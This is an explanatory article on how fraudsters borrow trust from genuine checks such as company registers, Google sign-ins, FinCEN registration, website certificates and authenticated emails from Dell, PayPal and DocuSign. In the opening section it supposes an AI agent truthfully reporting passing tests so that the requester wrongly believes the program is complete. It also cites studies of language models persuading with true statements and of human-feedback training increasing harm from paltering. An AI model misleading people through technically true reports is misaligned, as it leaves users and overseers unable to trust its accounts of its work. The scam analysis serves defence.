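# How deceivers gain trust by using genuine checks and services, and whether AI agents could do the same

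## What a genuine check proves, and how a deceiver can use one

Borrowed legitimacy is trust that someone gains from a genuine check that does not support their claim. A swindler may send a victim through Google's real sign-in page, or take the victim's money through a well-known payment company. The service works correctly, but the victim then believes something it never confirmed, such as that the people who sent the link are honest. The same problem may arise with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as search or code execution to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that writes a program can run five tests, truthfully report that all five passed, and leave the person who requested the program believing that it does everything they asked for.

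Such a deception involves three parties. The claimant is the person, firm or AI agent that wants the other side to believe something. The relying party decides whether to believe it. The checker is a third party whose service confirms something, such as a bank, a register, a sign-in provider or a software tool. The terms "claimant" and "relying party" come from online account security. NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical guidance on proving identity online, use both, though a claimant there is always a person whose identity a system is about to verify.

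Suppose a man advertises a used excavator online, and a buyer hesitates to send the deposit. The man gives the name and number of a company and suggests that the buyer look it up in the official register. The buyer finds an active, nine-year-old company and pays.

The check begins with a request about a subject, here the company with that number. The register's software tests whether the database holds a record under the number and what status the record has. An answer travels back to the buyer's screen. Then the buyer draws a conclusion, and this last step is entirely the buyer's own. The screen showed that a company exists. The buyer paid because he believed that the man on the telephone would deliver an excavator. Five questions help to find the gaps between the two:

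1. *What did the checker test?* The register's software looked for a record. It did not test whether the company owns an excavator or has ever delivered one. What a check tests, as opposed to what people take it to show, is its scope.
2. *Who wrote the content that the service passes on?* The record may describe a dealer in heavy machinery only because the person who registered the company typed those words into a form.
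3. *Which subject did the checker test?* The company may be real and respectable, and the man may have copied its number from its website.
4. *Who carried the request and the answer?* This route is the channel. A buyer who types in the register's address himself controls it. If he follows the seller's link or accepts a screenshot, the seller does.
5. *What did the relying party conclude?* The man may really own the company, and every line of the record may be accurate, and he may still keep the deposit and send nothing.

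A check can come through four of these questions in good order and mislead on the remaining one.

Engineers who design checks also distinguish a valid answer from a true claim. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a format for digital credentials, such as diplomas, with signatures that a computer can verify. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." After confirming that a credential is authentic and current, the party relying on it still has to consider who issued it and whom it is about, and judge the claims by its own rules. A valid signature on a diploma shows that the holder of a certain cryptographic key signed it, but not whether that key belongs to a reputable university.

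### Genuine and counterfeit checks

A check is genuine if the real checker carried it out and answered correctly. It is counterfeit if nobody carried it out or somebody forged the answer, as when a fraudster sends an auditor a bank confirmation that the bank never wrote. Many scams involve a lot of "verification" but no genuine check of the victim or the scammer.

The cybersecurity company Group-IB described one such scam in January 2026. Social media advertisements led people in Peru to copies of a bank's loan application page, which first asked for a national identity number. The page's code removed everything except digits and accepted any eight-digit result without checking it against a population register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Peruvian Loan Scam Harvests Cards and PINs via Fake Applications* says this early success built victims' confidence. After choosing a loan offer, victims reached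 a step called verification, where they could choose facial recognition or enter their bank card details. The scammers had built the facial recognition to always fail so that victims would use the card form. The site then asked for the online banking password and a six-digit PIN.

The site ran one real test, for the scammers' own benefit. It checked each card number with the Luhn algorithm, a checksum in which the last digit must agree with a sum computed from the others. This catches typing errors and most invented numbers. However, exactly one final digit passes for any given run of leading digits, so one random number in ten gets through, and the algorithm cannot show whether a bank ever issued the card. Infosecurity Magazine therefore overstated the check when it reported that the algorithm ensured that "only genuine cards proceed". The only genuine service the victim reached was the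 bank's official website, where the scam site sent them at the end, after announcing that the loan was under review.

A fake passport service in Mexico went further and charged for its imaginary checks. *Scarcity Scams* (2026), by the security company DomainTools, describes a copy of the Mexican foreign ministry's appointment portal that offered a nonexistent fast track, "Cita Express". The first fee, between 1,730 and 4,120 pesos, resembled the real price of a passport. Once the victim had paid, the site invented further requirements, such as "Biometric Validation" and "Identity Depuration", to justify demanding up to five more transfers, 11,360 pesos in all.

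Both sites copied the appearance of an institution that people associate with checks, but neither used a real identity check. A counterfeit can still help a deceiver abuse a genuine check later. The Mexican site also collected each victim's national identity code, which Mexican financial institutions use when they verify customers, according to DomainTools.

### Misleading with true statements

A claimant who can point to a genuine check may not have to say anything false. "It's an active company, look it up" can be entirely true. Psychologists call this paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In the paper's example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, and the car has twice failed to start in the past year. It would be a lie for the seller to answer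 "This car has never had problems", but paltering to answer that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Paltering also differs from what the paper calls lying by omission, in which the seller merely fails to correct a buyer who already assumes that the car is sound.

By the most widely accepted philosophical definition, a palter is not a lie, because a liar must make a statement he believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). In a story retold in PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading*, pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied, "Not far away." His answer was true, so by this definition he did not lie. Some philosophers reject the definition and count any statement made in order to deceive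 as a lie. Others keep the distinction but deny that it carries moral weight. The outcome for the buyer without an excavator, for example, is the same either way, and Webber (2023) attributes to the philosopher Jennifer Saul the argument that lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in the means.

Palters work because listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them. *When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people expect one another's remarks to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. A palterer tells the truth but exploits the other expectations. A buyer who asks for reassurance and receives a company number assumes the number is relevant to his worry and infers the connection himself.

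Rogers and colleagues tested how readily people palter and how well it works. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling the faulty car, with a one-dollar bonus if the sale went through. Each could tell the truth or give one misleading reply, which was the palter for some and the lie for others. Of those offered the palter, 71% used it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie had a better chance of producing a sale (80%, against 60%). Participants rated the palter as much more ethical, which seems to explain why more people used it.

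In a second experiment, 80 students played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who was actually working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use, which the buyer planned. When the students asked about the planned use, some heard the truth, some heard a lie, and the rest heard a palter: "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards, 92% of those told the truth believed that the buyer planned commercial use, compared with 8% after the palter and 3% after the lie. The lowest price they would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between palter and lie was not statistically significant, but a sample of 80 is too small to show that the two work equally well. Before they learned the facts, the students trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

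That changed once the deception was discovered, when truthful buyers scored 6.0 for honesty on a seven-point scale, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. In a later experiment, 98 pairs negotiated by online chat. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more per completed deal than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations collapsed, compared with 2% for the honest buyers, and the advantage disappeared when the failures were included. A negotiator who will meet the same people again has reason to worry about both a reputation for dishonesty and failed negotiations, while a fraudster who needs only one deposit from each victim has much less.

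Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project records who handled the data in her joint work. In its *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she helped collect data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. None of the results given here depends on that survey.

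More recent work with AI models suggests that true statements can mislead on a larger scale, though less powerfully than invented ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were undecided about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model was free to make things up, and by 4.6 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model stopped arguing for the theory, and about 6% of its claims were still false, so the 4.6-point rise doesn't measure paltering alone. But most of what the model said was accurate, and belief still moved towards conclusions that were overwhelmingly false. Costello and colleagues therefore distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global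 truth of the conclusion. The restriction to accurate arguments made a much larger difference here than in the land negotiation, where the palter did nearly as well as the lie. This is probably because the buyer of the land had an ideal misleading fact available, and many conspiracy theories offer nothing as good.

Training may also make paltering, or misleading people with true statements, more damaging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much worse people's decisions became when an AI assistant in a marketplace task used each of four evasive techniques. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale after standard training on human feedback, making it the most harmful of the four.

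People can mislead in this way without meaning to. Powell and colleagues studied a list of "myths" on the American Diabetes Association's website. One was that people with diabetes cannot eat sweets or chocolates, which is literally false but still a poor thing to dismiss as a myth. In their earlier work, people who read the list did worse on a test of basic diabetes knowledge than people who had not seen it. Similarly, with borrowed legitimacy, the gap between what a check shows and what someone concludes from it exists whether or not anybody planned it, so finding the gap does not by itself prove an intention to deceive.

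### Why a deceiver may prefer a genuine check

Powell and colleagues say paltering is attractive partly because it is harder to discover than a lie and easier to deny afterwards. A genuine check probably adds to its appeal, because the confirmation comes from a party with no stake in the deal. A sensible buyer discounts what a seller says about himself but doesn't have the same reason to discount a public register. But none of the experiments above included a checker, so we can only guess how much a check adds.

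The clearer advantage is that a genuine check survives inspection. Group-IB advises consumers to use only official channels and to look closely at web addresses. That advice is good against the fake Peruvian bank, but the man who wanted an excavator followed it exactly when he went to the official register and read a real record. A cautious friend who repeated the search would get the same true answer. In a related point about paltering by AI, Costello and colleagues say that fact-checkers cannot flag an accurate claim.

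Using a genuine check also takes less money and work than imitating one. The campaign that Group-IB traced across Latin America used about 370 web domains, and its operators had to write software to imitate each stage of a loan application. The excavator seller needs only a company number, and the state pays for the register. But he can't control what the register shows. No search of a company register will show that he owns an excavator, whereas a forger can produce a certificate of ownership with any serial number he likes. A deceiver who needs a particular false fact confirmed may therefore still have to forge evidence.

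Finally, the checker can do little to stop deceivers from using a genuine check. A bank that discovers a copy of its website can ask the hosting company to remove it, though this does not always end the fraud. DomainTools reports that the Mexican passport scam has gone on for years despite published warnings. The keepers of a company register have no fake to remove. They cannot delete an accurate record just because a stranger has quoted it, and closing the search page would harm every honest user. They may never hear of the fraud, since the victim's search looks like any other.

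## Registrations, certificates and sign-ins that certify less than people think

In the excavator example, the register's software showed only whether a company had a record. Three widely used checks are similarly narrow: the "Sign in with Google" button, registration with the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and the padlock in a browser's address bar. Fraudsters and dubious sellers have used all three to look trustworthy.

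### A real Google sign-in before the price list

In September 2026 the security company Malwarebytes reported on more than 100 websites that sold subscriptions, many of them to AI tools. Some used the names of existing products, including OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and the video editor DaVinci Resolve. One used the name of Omegle, a chat service that closed in 2023, and others promoted brands with no public history. The report traced all the sites to one commercial website kit (Dasic, 2026, *安価なツールキットを使って2,000ドルのAIサブスクリプションを販売する偽サイト*, Japanese edition).

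The kit is a legitimate product. It costs $249 once, plus about $2 for each extra template, and comes with working accounts, billing and file storage. Its seller advertises that a buyer can launch a product within an hour. The buyer supplies a name, a design and a description. Whoever ran these sites did not always finish that work, and one paid plan still had the word "boilerplate" in its name. The sites' prices ranged from under $10 a month to more than $2,000 a year. The fake GPT-6 Astra site offered plans at $89, $169 and $249 a month, so one subscriber on the top plan would cover the price of the kit in the first month.

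On the sites that Malwarebytes examined, the front-page buttons did nothing until the visitor signed in with Google, which led to the price list instead of the tool. Dasic found no way to try anything before paying. He adds that many honest services also charge in advance, and that we can't assume customers of the unfamiliar brands get nothing. But visitors cannot find out who is selling. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* that the sites usually gave no company name or business address, and that the only contact was an email address on the site's own domain.

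The sign-in was real. In a Google sign-in, the site sends the visitor's browser to Google's own address, where the visitor enters a password unless already signed in. Google then shows a consent screen that names the app and lists the data it requests. If the visitor agrees, Google sends the browser back to the site with confirmation that the visitor controls that Google account. The sites requested a name, an email address and a profile picture, but not access to Gmail or Google Drive.

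Google was therefore checking the visitor on behalf of the site. In NIST's terms, the visitor was the claimant and the site was the relying party. A visitor who trusts the site because of the Google page has the check backwards, since it identified him to the site and gave him very little information about the site itself.

He did learn something from the consent screen, though less than it seemed to offer. On one that Malwarebytes photographed, an app called "GPT-6 Astra" requested the visitor's details. Google's *Manage OAuth App Branding* (OAuth is the standard behind these sign-ins) says that users see only an app's domain until it passes "brand verification", after which its name and logo appear. If Google applied its rules, the fake product had passed that verification.

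Google's *Submit for brand verification* requires developers to prove they own the domain, keep a public home page that describes the app, and publish a privacy policy on the same domain. The branding must also represent the app accurately, and Google forbids names that people may confuse with another organisation's brand. But the automated review usually takes a few minutes, and a person looks at the application only in some cases, such as when the software cannot reach a result. Software can easily confirm that the form and the home page give the same name, but in this case the same operator had presumably written both. It is much harder to confirm that the applicant has any right to the name.

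The developer's contact address is probably the most useful information on the screen. Developers cannot make one up, because Google lets them choose only the account they are signed in with or a Google Group they manage. Malwarebytes saw several free webmail addresses among the contacts, and said this "is not proof of wrongdoing" but should raise questions about a service that claims to have millions of users. However, the address appears only after the user selects the app's name, and someone trying to sign in has little reason to do that.

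The misunderstanding probably lasts because people have learned to fear fake password pages. Visitors who check the address and find that it really is Google's have followed the usual advice, and they feel that the site that sent them there has passed a test. They have also used the same sign-in button on dozens of honest sites.

Google's *Learn about linked apps* tells users that other developers make these apps and that they should share data only with apps they trust, which means that the trust has to come from somewhere else. But Google also encourages developers to verify their branding because users will then be more likely to recognise the brand and grant access. Both pieces of advice concern access to data, not purchases, a distinction that a visitor on his way to a payment page is unlikely to make.

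### Registering with the US Treasury

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that collects information about money laundering and other financial crime. The firms it regulates include money services businesses (MSBs), such as money transmitters, currency exchangers and many companies that handle cryptocurrency for customers. US law requires MSBs to register with FinCEN, with few exceptions.

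Registering a money services business (MSB) with FinCEN takes less effort than opening most bank accounts. The owner or a controlling person completes and signs Form 107 within 180 days of founding the business, and renews the registration every two years. FinCEN charges no fee. It estimates that the first filing takes 50 minutes and a renewal 40, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Notice and Request for Comment on MSB Registration Form* (2026). FinCEN's *QUESTIONS & ANSWERS* says that the business appears on a public search page about two weeks after an electronic filing. The entry lists its names and address, its services, the states where it offers them, the number of branches, and the dates when the form was signed and received. The applicant supplies this information, and FinCEN says on its *MSB Registration Web site* that it "does not verify information submitted by the MSB".

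A listing therefore shows only that FinCEN received a form. It does not show that FinCEN gave permission to operate, because a firm has to register on the basis of what it already does. Filing a tax return is similar, in that it does not mean the tax office approves of the business. The register helps FinCEN and law enforcement identify and contact businesses, for example to serve legal papers. Permission comes from the states, and with very limited exceptions an MSB needs a licence from each state in which it operates.

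A December alert from FinCEN (2024) describes scammers who register with the agency to look legitimate. They often submit false information, which FinCEN's search page displays as submitted. They claim that FinCEN has vetted, approved or licensed them on websites, in apps and press releases, and on Facebook, X and Telegram. Some post a copy of the registration, and others send potential victims to the search page to check for themselves.

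Some of these scammers take part in "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends someone online and gradually steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The victim may buy the cryptocurrency through an ordinary exchange and then send it to the "registered" business. FinCEN (2026) linked nearly $13 billion to suspected digital asset scams run by overseas scam centres, but that figure includes scams that didn't involve false claims about registration.

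A scammer who said only "We are registered with FinCEN" would be paltering, or misleading people with a true statement. "FinCEN has licensed us" is a lie, since FinCEN does not license these businesses. The genuine listing makes the lie harder to catch, because a suspicious victim who looks the company up will find it on a government website. Only someone who knows the difference between registration and licensing will notice that the entry doesn't support the claim. That difference is easy to miss because in everyday use "registered" can imply that someone has been tested. A registered nurse, for example, has had to pass an examination.

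The FBI's *Alert on Cryptocurrency Money Services Businesses* (2024) tells Americans to check whether a money transmitting service is on FinCEN's register before they use it, but immediately adds that a listing is "not a recommendation, certification of legitimacy, or endorsement".

The two instructions are consistent, because a missing entry means much more than an entry does. Honest firms have good reason to register, since the form is free and the Treasury recently drew attention to a $37 million penalty against a business that failed to file it. A new service may still be within the 180 days it has to register, but an established one that is missing has probably broken the law, and its customers may lose access to their money if the police move against it. A fraudster can fill in the form as easily as anyone else, so the register is useful only for ruling services out. That is hard to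 keep in mind after following the FBI's instructions and finding the service's name on a government website.

FinCEN could in principle verify what applicants write, but it would need staff to examine the businesses on its register, which numbered 39,713 in early 2012. In April 2026, 16 months after its alert, it proposed to renew Form 107 without change.

### The padlock and the second Stripe

A website certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and every browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. When someone opens an "https" address, the site's server sends its certificate. The browser checks the signature and expiry date, compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar, and makes the server prove that it holds the matching secret key.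 The browser and server then encrypt everything they exchange. For many years browsers displayed a padlock when these steps had succeeded.

To get an ordinary website certificate, an applicant only has to show that he controls the domain, for instance by placing a particular file on the site. Software handles the whole process, and the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt has issued these certificates for free since 2015. A fraudster who buys a new domain does control it, so he passes the check without cheating. The AI subscription sites had secure connections too. As Dasic points out, the padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, not who runs the site, much as email authentication confirms which domain sent a message but not whether the sender is honest.

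Even official explanations sometimes overstate what a certificate proves. FinCEN tells visitors in a banner on its website that the "https" at the start of the address "ensures that you are connecting to the official website". Visitors can rely on this only if they also check that the address ends in fincen.gov, because the US government reserves .gov domains for public bodies. A copy of the site at another address could have its own valid certificate and display the same banner.

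From 2007, certificate authorities sold "extended validation" certificates, which were supposed to establish who was behind a site. Before issuing one, they also confirmed that the applicant was a legally existing company. Browsers showed the company's name, usually in green, beside the site's address.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how little the company name on a certificate proves. American companies register with individual states, and a name registered in one state can still be registered in another. The payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, so Carroll was able to form his own "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and get an extended validation certificate for his website. The company cost him $100 and the certificate $77. The work took him less than an hour, and he had the certificate about two days after forming the company.

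Chrome then displayed "Stripe, Inc [US]" next to his site's address. Apple's Safari was worse because it showed the company's name instead of the address, hiding the one clue that would have helped. The certificate named Kentucky as the place of incorporation, but a visitor had to open its details to see this and know that the famous Stripe was incorporated in Delaware.

Carroll had forged nothing, and Comodo, the authority that issued the certificate, had made no error. Comodo checked that a company called "Stripe, Inc" existed and had requested the certificate, and both were true. It still revoked the certificate in 2018. The revocation affected only that website, and anyone else who registered a famous company's name in a different state could have obtained another accurate certificate in the same way.

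Browser makers responded by making the check less prominent. Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it into a secondary panel in autumn 2019, and Google cited research in which users did not seem to behave more cautiously when the name was missing. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders. Google said that nearly all phishing sites now used https and that most people misunderstood the lock.

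In July 2018, Chrome began marking every unencrypted page as "Not secure". It now warns people when a page fails the check and shows little when a page passes. The FBI's advice about FinCEN's register follows the same logic, but readers have to remember that advice, while the browser applies its check automatically. Google's consent screen still does the opposite, displaying an app's chosen name and logo if the app passes brand verification.

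### What the three checks exclude

These checks are useful even if a fraudster can pass all of them, because each prevents a different kind of harm from the one the victims suffered here.

Encryption protects people from anyone who can intercept their traffic to a website. In 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser extension that let a person in a café take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of others on the same open wireless network. It required no special skill, and it worked because those sites encrypted little beyond the login. Widespread https ended that attack. It also stops a network operator from secretly altering a page, or from sending visitors who typed a bank's correct address to an imitation without triggering a browser warning. Extended validation added a little protection, because the applicant needed a registered company, which costs money and leaves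 records.

Signing in with Google keeps the user's password from the site. If a site has its own login form, the operator may obtain a password that the visitor also uses for email, and can often use the mailbox to reset the passwords to the visitor's other accounts. Google shares only the user's name, email address and picture unless the user agrees to share more. A customer of the fake GPT-6 Astra site could therefore lose the subscription fee but keep control of the Google account. Users can also disconnect the site later, although it may keep the details it has already received. The sign-in does not protect anything users give the site afterwards, and several of the sites asked visitors to upload documents or recordings.

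FinCEN's register excludes the fewest applicants, because the bureau relies on punishing violations afterwards. Filing a false registration is an offence, with civil penalties of up to $10,289 for each day a wilful violation continues. Running a money transmitting business without registering it properly can bring up to five years in prison. These penalties matter to a shopkeeper in Ohio who cashes cheques, but probably much less to the criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that run most of the large investment scams.

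Still, a false filing gives other people something to examine. When FinCEN analysed a selection of fraudulent registrations, it found that the businesses generally shared the same street addresses and had no licences from the states where they claimed to operate. Anyone can look up those licences in a free public database, NMLS Consumer Access, and doing so would have exposed most of the businesses in that selection. Similarly, Malwarebytes concluded that one operator or a closely connected group was behind the AI subscription sites, partly because their developers' email addresses were so alike.

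## Genuine emails from trusted companies that carry a fraudster's words

FinCEN's register displays whatever an applicant typed into a form, but the victim has to look it up. Company email systems can deliver a stranger's words to the victim's inbox. An online shop's order confirmation repeats the address the customer entered, and a payment service forwards the note that came with a payment. The company wrote most of the message, but somebody else wrote a line or two, often with nothing to show which lines those are. The standards that protect email from forgery don't help here, because they cover where a message came from and not who wrote the content.

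### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC confirm

An email has two sender addresses, much as a letter may have one on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Mail servers use the envelope address, for instance to return undeliverable messages, while the reader sees the one in the "From" line. Originally, anyone who ran a mail server could put any address in either place. Three standards now make this harder, all of which deal with domains, the part of an address after the @ sign.

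*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how the owner of a domain can publish which machines may use its name, so that the receiving server can check whether the machine handing over a message is one of them. But a fraudster can pass SPF with an envelope address at his own domain and still write a bank's address in the "From" line.

With DKIM, the sending system signs a short digest of the message with a secret key and names the domain that takes responsibility for it. The receiving server gets the matching public key from that domain's records to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the signed parts have not changed since somebody with the domain's key signed them. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) distinguishes the signer's identity from the supposed author's, and DKIM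 deals only with the signer.

DMARC connects these results to the address that the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the "From" line. The match can be exact, but most domain owners accept any domain of the same organisation. Owners can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. This prevents much forgery, but Herr and Levine (2026) warn in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that a pass does not guarantee that a message is "safe or desirable". They list content analysis among the things that DMARC does not cover.

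Suppose a stranger types a phone number into a form on a shop's website, and the shop's software copies it into an email. The email correctly passes all three checks: SPF because the shop's own server sends it, DKIM because the software signs it after inserting the number, and DMARC because the domain in the "From" line is the shop's. The DKIM signature even protects the stranger's text, since removing the number in transit would make the signature invalid.

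Passing these checks also affects how spam filters treat a message. Herr and Levine explain that once a receiver can reliably tie messages to a domain, it can judge them by that domain's reputation. A shop that has sent millions of honest receipts has a good reputation, which benefits the fraudster's message too. Both the filter and an AI agent that reads text from a trusted tool are relying parties.

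### The Dell order

*Parasitizing trust* (Brown, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes one such case. People received an email from Dell's order system with the subject "We have your order", listing a copy of Microsoft Project Standard 2024 for $736.09. The "Ship To" and "Bill To" fields, which should hold a name and address, contained the words "Confirmed Order" and "Call Our Sales Team" and a fraudster's phone number, labelled "Helpline".

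Somebody had put these phrases into Dell's system in place of a customer's details. The system accepted them as ordinary details and copied them into its usual template. Zorz (2026) writes in *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* that the attacker supplied only the number. But the attacker must also have supplied the phrases around it, and presumably chose a product expensive enough to alarm people.

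Dell's system signed and sent the message, which then went through forwarding services before it reached the recipients' mail systems, where DKIM and DMARC passed. SPF often fails after forwarding, or passes only for the forwarder's domain, because the forwarder's server is the last to handle the message. DMARC needs only SPF or DKIM to pass for Dell's domain, so the intact DKIM signature was enough. Because a signature can stay valid after forwarding, it does not prove that Dell sent the message to the person reading it.

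That person sees an expensive order he never placed. If he is careful, he checks the sender's address, which is Dell's. He wants to cancel the order, and the email gives a phone number for doing so. Security software mostly looks for malicious links and attachments, and the email needs neither. Once he calls, the fraudster can ask for card details or a password, or offer "remote assistance" and take control of his computer.

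Dell's email showed that its system had received an order, but not that the recipient had placed it or that Dell's staff would answer the helpline. The template probably seemed safe to its designers because the person who fills in an address field is normally the one who reads it in the confirmation, and a customer doesn't mistake his own address for a message from Dell. But a recipient could make that mistake when the field contains a stranger's text.

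### How common the method is

A second campaign used order confirmations from the office supplies retailer Staples. The supposed purchase was an iPad, and the customer detail fields contained a helpline number next to Staples' real corporate address. Talos observed about 1,400 messages across the Dell and Staples campaigns. The total was probably higher, since Talos sees only part of the world's email. The figure also doesn't measure how many people called.

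Brown reports that fraudsters abused more than 25 legitimate platforms within a year, including services for file sharing, surveys, payments and AI. Some fraudsters enter a victim's email address in a sign-up form and put their message in the name or company field, so that it arrives in the platform's welcome email. According to IntelFusions' *Real Staples and Dell order emails carry phone scams* (2026), Talos stresses that this is not yet a broad shift. Fraudsters have also used delivery failure notices, which can quote the message that supposedly failed. One that Talos found contained a fake notice about shared files. People may open these failure notices because they think of them as technical faults.

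In April 2026 Brown had already described two campaigns that used workplace software. One used GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Each change they save has a written description, which GitHub emails to the project's other members. Fraudsters filled these descriptions with false billing details and support numbers. The other campaign used Jira, Atlassian's tool for managing projects and help desks. The fraudsters set up their own projects, put the fraudulent text in the project's name or welcome message, and had Jira invite their victims. Brown thinks Jira suits this purpose because employees have learned to treat notices from the IT help desk as urgent. Messages from both services passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

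Over five days, 1.20% of the mail that Talos saw from GitHub's notification address had the "invoice" lure in its subject line. The share peaked on February 17 at about 2.89%, or one message in 35. Counting other lures would raise these figures. But some programmers write billing software and have honest reasons to mention invoices, and Brown says only that the messages were "likely" part of the abuse. Still, this is a large share for a single type of scam on a service that programmers use every day.

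### Invoices from PayPal and DocuSign

PayPal lets people send each other invoices that include a custom message. In *Attack Techniques*, ericlaw, a blogger who works on Microsoft's security software, shows invoices whose message suggests that the money has already been taken and gives a number to call. Microsoft's Outlook displayed one with the notice "This message is from a trusted sender". PayPal had sent the email, but the notice also applied to the text that the fraudster had written. Victims who don't call may instead follow the link to the real PayPal site. Another *Attack Techniques* post points out that PayPal may not ask for a password on a device it remembers. Victims are then a few clicks away from paying the fraudster.

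Graphika, a company that investigates online deception, describes a variant in *Phishing With Real Bait* (2026). Scammers send their target one cent through PayPal, which emails the target about the real payment. The email includes the scammers' note, which mentions a much larger payment, often $499.99, and gives a phone number for a "PayPal Billing Team". The scammers tell anyone who calls that their account has been hacked. The report also describes scammers who named an account on Meta's business platform "Meta Agency Partner Program". Meta's system sent their invitations from its real domain, with links to fake partnership pages.

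DocuSign, a service for signing documents online, has less reason to restrict what strangers write, because its business is delivering other people's documents. HC3's *E-Signature Platform Abused in Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an alert from the US health department, describes fake invoices in the names of companies such as Norton and PayPal. Fraudsters sent them from genuine DocuSign accounts, hoping to use the recipient's signature to authorise a payment. Adobe's signing service has the same weakness. Cisco Talos' *PDFs portable documents or perfect deliveries for phish* includes a fake PayPal document that Adobe delivered in 2025.

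HC3 advises recipients to double-check the sender's address and look for the security code in DocuSign's notification. Both steps would expose an imitation of DocuSign, but these emails really came from DocuSign and presumably had the code. HC3's advice to require additional approval for payments is better, as long as the second person checks whether the company owes the money instead of just rereading the email.

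### Why blocking the sender is a poor remedy

Someone who reports the PayPal invoice in Outlook can choose "Report and Block", which, as ericlaw points out, blocks all future email from PayPal, including legitimate messages. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. On the worst day of the GitHub campaign, a company that blocked GitHub's notification address would have lost about 34 other messages for every "invoice" message it stopped. The fraudsters could still have moved to another platform.

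Blocking the telephone number harms almost nobody, but it works only until the scammers switch to another. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* notes that some internet telephone services let customers get numbers quickly and automatically, which suits scammers. But scammers sometimes reuse a number. For example, Cisco Talos found the same one on four consecutive days in emails posing as Geek Squad, Best Buy's computer repair service. A list of known numbers can therefore catch later messages in a campaign, if security companies share it within hours or days.

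### What would work better

Talos proposes that companies check who triggered a notification as well as which server sent it. In Brown's version, a company compares the account behind each notification with its own directory and quarantines messages triggered by unknown accounts. If a firm's staff use Jira only with one another, this would stop a stranger's invitation and let all their normal Jira mail through. The method suits GitHub less well, because strangers legitimately contribute to public projects there. The mail system must also identify the account responsible, and the sender's address may not be enough. The GitHub scams came from the same "noreply" address as honest notifications. A private customer of Dell has no directory to consult, and a fraudster who takes over a colleague's account would pass the check.

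Brown also recommends watching the platforms' activity logs for suspicious new projects, to catch a campaign before any email goes out. But these fraudsters used their own accounts, and a customer can normally read only the logs of its own accounts. GitHub and Atlassian are in a much better position to spot such projects.

The platforms could also control what people type. Talos wants them to reject or flag telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent support language in fields where these don't belong. IntelFusions adds that they should check the text before storing it and again before putting it into an email. This is probably the best remedy for the Dell case, since "Call Our Sales Team" is not a plausible address, and it would protect every recipient without any effort from them. However, fraudsters would try other wordings, and strict rules would reject some honest customers with unusual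 addresses. The remedy is also weaker for fields that accept more general text. A note with a PayPal payment may properly include a telephone number, and invoices are a normal thing to send through DocuSign.

ericlaw suggests a rule that avoids judging the text. Services should, where possible, email only people who have agreed to receive their messages, and should write the request for that agreement entirely themselves. An online shop could apply the same idea by leaving the address fields out of its emails until the recipient has confirmed the order. The cost would be small but real, since customers use these emails to notice mistakes in their address.

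Recipients can protect themselves by confirming the message through a separate route. For risky requests, Brown recommends that companies require staff to go to the official site instead of following a link. For an unexpected order, IntelFusions advises looking up the retailer's support line and never calling the number in the email. Someone who did this with the Dell message would reach Dell's real staff, and their card statement would show whether they had paid anything. This works however the fraudster phrased the text, but it depends on a worried person stopping to think, and nobody will do it for all the dozens of notifications that arrive in a working day.

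Checking through a separate route also helps little if the fraudster's words appear there too. A man who receives the one-cent payment and logs in to PayPal will probably find the payment there with the same note, because the transaction is real. He has to look at the amount and ignore the note. The problem is worse on Poshmark, an app for selling used clothes. Graphika describes scammers who posed as administrators and sent users a "verification" link inside the app, after which Poshmark emailed an alert containing the same link. A user who distrusted the email and opened the app to check would have found the scammer's message there.

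## Real checks made on the wrong person or machine

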